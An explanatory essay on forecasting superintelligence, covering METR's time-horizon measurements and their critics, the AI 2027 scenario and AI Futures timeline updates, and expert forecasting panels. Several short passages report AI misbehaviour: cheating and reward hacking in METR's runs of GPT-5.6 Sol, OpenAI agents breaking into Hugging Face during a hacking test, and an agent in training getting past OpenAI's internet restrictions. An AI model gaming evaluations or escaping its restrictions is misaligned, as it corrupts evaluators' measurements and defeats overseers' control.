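Cheating caused a larger problem in June 2026. METR checks its runs for reward hacking, and human reviewers can change the score. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs with cheating. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. The highest and lowest are 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. That range is too wide to show whether the model can do a week's work.

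### Is human time a good ruler?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but rejects the premise that the time an expert needs measures how difficult a problem is. Human time can be a poor guide to what is difficult for a computer. People take much longer to multiply two ten-digit numbers than to recognise a friend, yet for decades multiplication was far easier for computers.

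The best reply is that the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates on METR's tasks. Human time is therefore a good predictor of success on these tasks, though it might work badly on a different set.

Human time also tracks difficulty for AI unevenly within the collection. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) allowed the relation between the two to curve instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started near the bottom of this flat range, so some of the fast growth of 2023 and 2024 may be an artefact. But growth continued beyond the flat range, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet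 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, which is a doubling every three to four months.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin calls the people METR timed an exceedingly small and biased sample. In the original study, only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR's task times ignore the failures. If the people who finished a hard task were unusually quick, the task looks shorter than it is.

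ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human task times affect the trend. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would change if the error grew with task length, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR. Fox reports in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that a co-author of the original study has answered the critics and argues that its central findings stand.

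So Witkin's criticism is a good reason to distrust the claim that a model has a 12-hour horizon, but a weaker reason to distrust the doubling time.

### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and software can score them. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. METR later found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

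The time horizon also depends on how well the people being timed know the code. On a small set of METR's own software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio applied generally, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work by someone who knows the project.

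Ramez Naam, who is sceptical of an intelligence explosion, compares METR's chart with company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that extrapolating METR's trend gives values 33 to 41 times as high, and that the gap is growing. The contractor ratio could explain much of a 33-fold gap, but even at its maximum of 18 it leaves almost a factor of two unexplained.

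The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to each month's two success rates puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. These estimates are crude, particularly at 80%, which lies well outside the data. But they suggest how Naam and METR can both be partly right, since the agents got much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones.

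In Kwa and colleagues' data, by contrast, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but grew just as fast. At that ratio, reaching 80% reliability on tasks of a given length takes a little over two extra doublings, or about nine months if each doubling takes four months. If OpenAI's pattern is typical of real work, the wait could be far longer.

### Could growth beat the exponential?

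If an agent makes an uncorrected mistake in 1% of its steps, its chance of finishing n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 50% at 69 steps. Lowering the error rate to 0.8%, 0.6%, 0.4% and then 0.2% raises this 50% horizon to 86, 115, 173 and then 346 steps. Each equal cut multiplies the horizon by more than the last, and an agent that made no uncorrected mistakes would have no limit. If each generation of models instead halves the error rate, the horizon doubles each time, so it grows exponentially.

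The time horizon may also grow faster because long projects may require mostly the same skills. Someone who can run a six-month project may need to learn little more to run a twelve-month one. AI could also shorten each doubling by helping with research, if the feedback is strong enough.

The record so far doesn't settle the matter. METR tried fitting a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, to models up to March 2025, and it fitted much worse than an exponential. But those data end before AI was giving its developers much help. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, a forecast covered in the next section, had that horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. But Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours in early 2026, only a few months behind the curve.

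Growth could also slow, since developers can't keep raising RL compute tenfold at a time. When METR explained its choice of curve, it had not seen time horizons' growth slowing. It also points out that fitting an S-curve to data from before growth slows gives very unstable estimates of the ceiling.

### Which horizon would be enough?

Nobody has established what time horizon agents would need to automate AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* says agents may match people at "challenging months-long research projects" in under a decade if trends hold. The faster trends in the table reach a 50% horizon of 500 hours, about three months of work, in 2027. But agents that complete well-specified tasks of that length half the time could still need people to choose the projects.

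A laboratory might also manage with a shorter time horizon. METR counts a job as long only if nobody can easily split it up, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. If managers can divide most research into week-long pieces, agents with a one-week horizon could do a large share of it. The remaining work, such as deciding how to divide the research, would then limit how fast the research goes.

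METR tested some of that work in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who helped to run the shadow evaluations, said he wasn't surprised. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

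Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense requires much more than skill at software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looks for the same trend in other fields, including self-driving and computer use. Growth was also exponential in those fields, but the horizons differed widely, and METR warns that much of the data is less robust. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

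If one field's horizon is 100 times shorter than another's and both double every four months, it is 6.6 doublings behind, or only a little over two years. But METR could compare only fields that already had a benchmark, which leaves out most work that is hard to score. A doctor's skill at calming a frightened patient, for example, has no obvious length in hours. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that the original study provides little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts of the time.

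Lewis (2026) argues more generally in *General capability* that no existing scale can show how much better one AI system is than another, because equal steps on a benchmark need not be equal steps in ability. Measuring tasks in hours doesn't solve this, since Fithian's flat stretch shows that equal multiples of time can be very unequal in difficulty. Kwa and colleagues' method also takes a task's length from people who completed it, so it can't measure tasks that no person can do, and those are the tasks that would distinguish a superintelligence from a very good employee.

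## AI 2027, its successors and the expert panels

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast of superintelligence by the indirect route. It tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company that automates its own research, and has two endings, one in which companies race ahead and one in which they slow down. The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after working at OpenAI, published the scenario in April 2025. The team later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's own median was 2027 when he started writing and 2028 by the time the scenario came out.

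### From coding to superintelligence

In *AI 2027*, coding agents called Agent-2 and Agent-3 take over most of OpenBrain's research and speed up its progress tenfold. They produce Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, whose successors are superintelligent by the end of 2027.

The dates after automated coding come from a separate model, the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*. For each step from one milestone to the next, it uses two numbers: how many years human researchers would take to make the step through better software, without help from AI, and the progress multiplier, which is how much faster research goes once AI at the current milestone is doing it.

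| Milestone | Median forecast (range) | Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Human-only years to the next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 | 250 | 95 |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

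At a constant 25 times human speed, 19 years of research would take about nine months. But the multiplier rises. If it climbs from 25 to 250 by a constant percentage with each year's worth of progress, the same 19 years of research take less than four months, and the next 95 years take about two months.

Nearly all of these estimates depend on judgement. No one has observed a research team working at 250 times human speed, and the 80% interval for the 95-year figure runs from 2.4 years to a million. Even at 2,000 times human speed, a million years of research would take 500 years. Scott Alexander, writing about *AI 2027*, says the estimates came partly from asking AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers but no extra compute. Most said somewhat faster, and the model compounds such gains over many rounds. Whether they compound in practice depends on the conditions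 discussed with the economic models.

### Where the coding date came from

The takeoff starts from a superhuman coder, which the scenario places in March 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* defines this as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading company does, much faster and more cheaply. It estimates the date in two ways. One extends METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon such a coder would need. The other, called "benchmarks and gaps", predicts when AI will reach the top score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds the time needed to close the gaps between that score and real engineering work.

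A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* says the second method has a poor record because people keep discovering new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. Another commenter, replying in the same discussion, accepts the warning but says it was more obvious with earlier benchmarks that solving them fell far short of what superhuman coding requires.

The forecasters then adjusted the model's output for factors it left out. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* gives the medians before and after this adjustment for the project's Eli Lifland, his co-forecaster Nikola Jurkovic and three forecasters at the company FutureSearch.

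| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| After adjustment | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

The adjustments allowed for government intervention, trouble at the leading laboratories, and companies having priorities other than coding. Lifland's and FutureSearch's 80% intervals extended past 2050 in both rows. The forecasters' medians differed by up to five years even though they all used the same framework.

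### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a blogger who writes as titotal went through the timelines model's equations and code. One main target was a curve that the team used in a large share of its simulations, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

On such a curve, the starting point has little effect on the arrival date. A horizon of one hour grows to a work-year of 2,000 hours in 27 months, and a horizon of one minute does so in 33. With ordinary exponential growth, starting at one minute instead of one hour would add almost two years. titotal argued that the evidence didn't justify giving this curve so much weight, and that a graph the team had shared on social media didn't look like a typical run of its own model.

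The team accepted the criticism of the graph and promised to do better. It dropped one of its arguments for the accelerating curve. It also accepted that its RE-Bench forecasts fitted badly with the time-horizon trend, and that the model might therefore be better without RE-Bench. The team had guessed the maximum RE-Bench score because it needed one to fit a curve, and it defended this as better than not fitting a curve.

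The critique seriously weakens the model as evidence for any particular date. The data couldn't show which curve was right, so the forecast rested mainly on the team's reasons for preferring one. The critique doesn't show that the date is wrong, though, and the fast growth in METR's measurements since mid-2025 has made an early date more plausible than it looked then.

### A new model and a change of direction

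In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both models with a single one, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It simulates the automation of coding, then of "research taste" (skill at choosing which experiments to run), and then the intelligence explosion. It put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because the team now expected smaller gains from AI before that point.

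Newspapers reported this as a retreat. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying The Guardian, gave the new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 AI 2027's authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found progress at roughly two-thirds of the expected pace. Second Thoughts objected that this grade, 65%, mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The measure most relevant to the scenario's argument, how much AI was speeding up research, was only 17% of the prediction. An AI 2027 author replied that AI companies' revenue, which had been at 80% of the prediction, had since exceeded it.

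The forecasts then moved the other way. The new milestone is the automated coder, a system so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports Kokotajlo's change in April, and AI Productivity (2026) reports Lifland's.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
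| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August values come from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029. Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles were January 2027 and April 2030, while Lifland's were June 2027 and October 2070.

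By August, the team had stopped relying on time horizons alone, partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need. Its favourite alternative uses coding uplift, U, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. If U − 1 doubles every D months, an automated coder arrives after

D × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U − 1))

months, where U_AC is the uplift at which companies would no longer need human engineers. Kokotajlo's estimates were U = 2, D = 5 and U_AC = 20. That is 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

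The forecast date depends heavily on how much AI helps engineers today. Anthropic's staff survey gave a U of 4, and with the 3.6-month doubling time that the team derived from it, the date moves to June 2027. If U is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest possible value, the five-month doubling time gives a date of spring 2030.

A third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he chose the inputs to all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at results while choosing inputs. Lifland then moved his forecast later to allow for unknown flaws in the model and a possible shortage of data. Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance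 of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

### After METR's report

METR's November report on Anthropic changed the forecasts within days. The report's estimates imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model forecast, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%.

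All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The post concentrates on these milestones rather than the automated coder, but the coder should arrive no later, since a company that no longer needs human researchers would hardly need human programmers. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*.

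Some of the new estimates extend recent trends. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude does gives a date of late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The team also reran its main model and kept only the simulations in which the speed-up reaches 1.7 by November 2026. The median date in those simulations is February 2027.

That last result calls for caution because keeping only the fastest few percent of simulated futures is bound to give early dates, and the method treats METR's figure as exact. At the low end of METR's range, where Anthropic's overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.24, which is much closer to the model's prediction. Most of the methods also depend on the same source, Anthropic's records from a single year. Lifland and colleagues looked for why their model had been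 wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first largely endorsed METR's findings but now thinks that extra compute for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. METR had ruled out only faster growth in training compute as a cause. Naam cites a similar finding by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that increased spending and other inputs seem to account for much of the acceleration. Naam also calculates that the original *AI 2027* curve overestimates the length of tasks AI can do reliably inside OpenAI and Google by a factor of more than 100. If he is right, AI progress is five months ahead of the scenario on one measure but far behind it on another.

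These forecasts come from a small group of people who read and cite one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that many of their premises are still hotly contested, and that even within this community most people expect extreme risks to be years rather than months away.

### As fast as technically feasible

Since August 2026, the AI Futures forecasts have explicitly assumed that AI progress is as fast as technically feasible, for example with no government intervention to slow it down. Before that, the forecasters were unclear about this, and some of them made this assumption while their published material implied the opposite.

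The assumption stopped being true almost as soon as they wrote it down. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 18 August, two days after the forecast came out, OpenAI announced that it had imposed a two-week pause on RL training meant for deployment. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

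A longer interruption followed in September, after an agent in training got past OpenAI's internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India (September 2026) quoted the company's promise to pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *AI #195* reports that it had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November.

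Pauses of this length barely move the dates. If developers stopped for two months in every twelve, a milestone 12 months away would arrive in a little over 14. A long pause agreed across the industry, which Lifland and colleagues call for, would delay it far more. The condition also makes the forecasts harder to grade. If no superhuman researcher arrives in 2027 and companies have paused several times, the forecasters could reasonably say their condition was not met, and nobody could tell how much of the delay came from the pauses.

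### What the panels ask

Panels and surveys need no model of how AI will improve itself. They ask many people for their own probabilities and combine the answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, people with an excellent record on ordinary forecasting questions. It requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The median keeps a few extreme opinions from dominating, but it hides how widely the panel disagrees.

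*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey by AI Impacts, a research project, of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some respondents named the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and others gave the probability that it would happen by fixed dates. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but not until 2116 for machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply.

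The two events should happen close together, since an occupation consists of tasks. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view of either date, and that their answers depended largely on the wording.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, averages probability distributions that anyone can submit and revise at any time, giving recent ones more weight. In July 2026, its median date was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The second milestone requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a complicated model car, so a delay in robotics would postpone it even if software had already surpassed people at research.

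### From 2028 to 2050

Kokotajlo's forecast of mid-2028 and the expert panel's forecast of 2050 both date from spring 2026, so new evidence cannot explain the 22-year gap. But the forecasts are for different events. Kokotajlo's is for automated coding, and an automated coder could still be very bad at law or medicine. When the AI Futures team expected automated coding in the early 2030s, it expected superintelligence in 2034, so getting from one to the other might take two to four years. Adding that to Kokotajlo's date gives 2030 to 2032.

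The panel also had to allow for regulation, pauses and wars, while the AI Futures forecasts assume that none of these slow progress. If such obstacles halved the pace of progress from April 2026 onwards, a far bigger effect than that of this year's pauses, the forecast would fall between 2034 and 2038. That would still leave 12 to 16 years of the original gap.

Adjusting for the other differences between the forecasts doesn't narrow the gap. The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gives an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, so the median would be later. The AI Futures team's standard of performance isn't lower than the panel's either. The team requires AI to beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while the panel requires performance at the 90th percentile of professionals.

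On these rough figures, more than half of the gap is real disagreement, and it has grown since November. Much of the disagreement is about what happens after AI can do AI research. Tadepalli points out that people who expect a long wait usually think progress will then depend on things outside the laboratory, such as collecting data in other fields. METR's report is strong evidence for faster AI research but does not cover that later step, which is just another research milestone in the AI Futures model. Someone could therefore accept every number in METR's report and still reasonably expect superintelligence to be decades away.

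### How past forecasts have fared

Kokotajlo has the best record of the individual forecasters discussed here. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote a forecast of AI up to 2026 that Alexander considers largely right in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He expected AI to win at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the United States to limit chip exports to China in 2024, but both happened in 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that had not appeared by the time of Alexander's post. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so his praise is not independent, but anyone can check the public forecast.

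*AI 2027* has predicted the general direction well but the details less well. In August 2026 the authors estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90% of the pace it predicted. The scenario's early-2026 chapter on automated coding was accurate, but China had not merged its AI projects as the next chapter predicted, and public interest in AI had grown much less than predicted, according to the survey the authors had chosen. Research speed-up had the worst score in February but was five months ahead of the scenario in November, partly because METR's estimate had replaced the authors' own.

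The panels have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it has. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. Models reached gold-medal scores in 2025. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to distrust the 2050 forecast, though the panels could be wrong about benchmarks and still be right about work that benchmarks don't cover.

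AI Impacts' survey respondents have predicted some advances too late and others too early. In 2016, they expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best students in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest. Within ten years, models were solving open research problems. But they also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant within about six years, which didn't happen. Their median forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

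The Metaculus forecast has moved even further. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours wrote in 2025 that, over four years, the forecast time until AGI had fallen from 50 years to five. A change that large means the earlier estimate was a very poor guide, even though forecasts should move with new evidence.

AI may soon produce better forecasts of its own progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first, and they did much worse. The AI Futures dates and the panel's date of 2050 are both answers to conditional questions.
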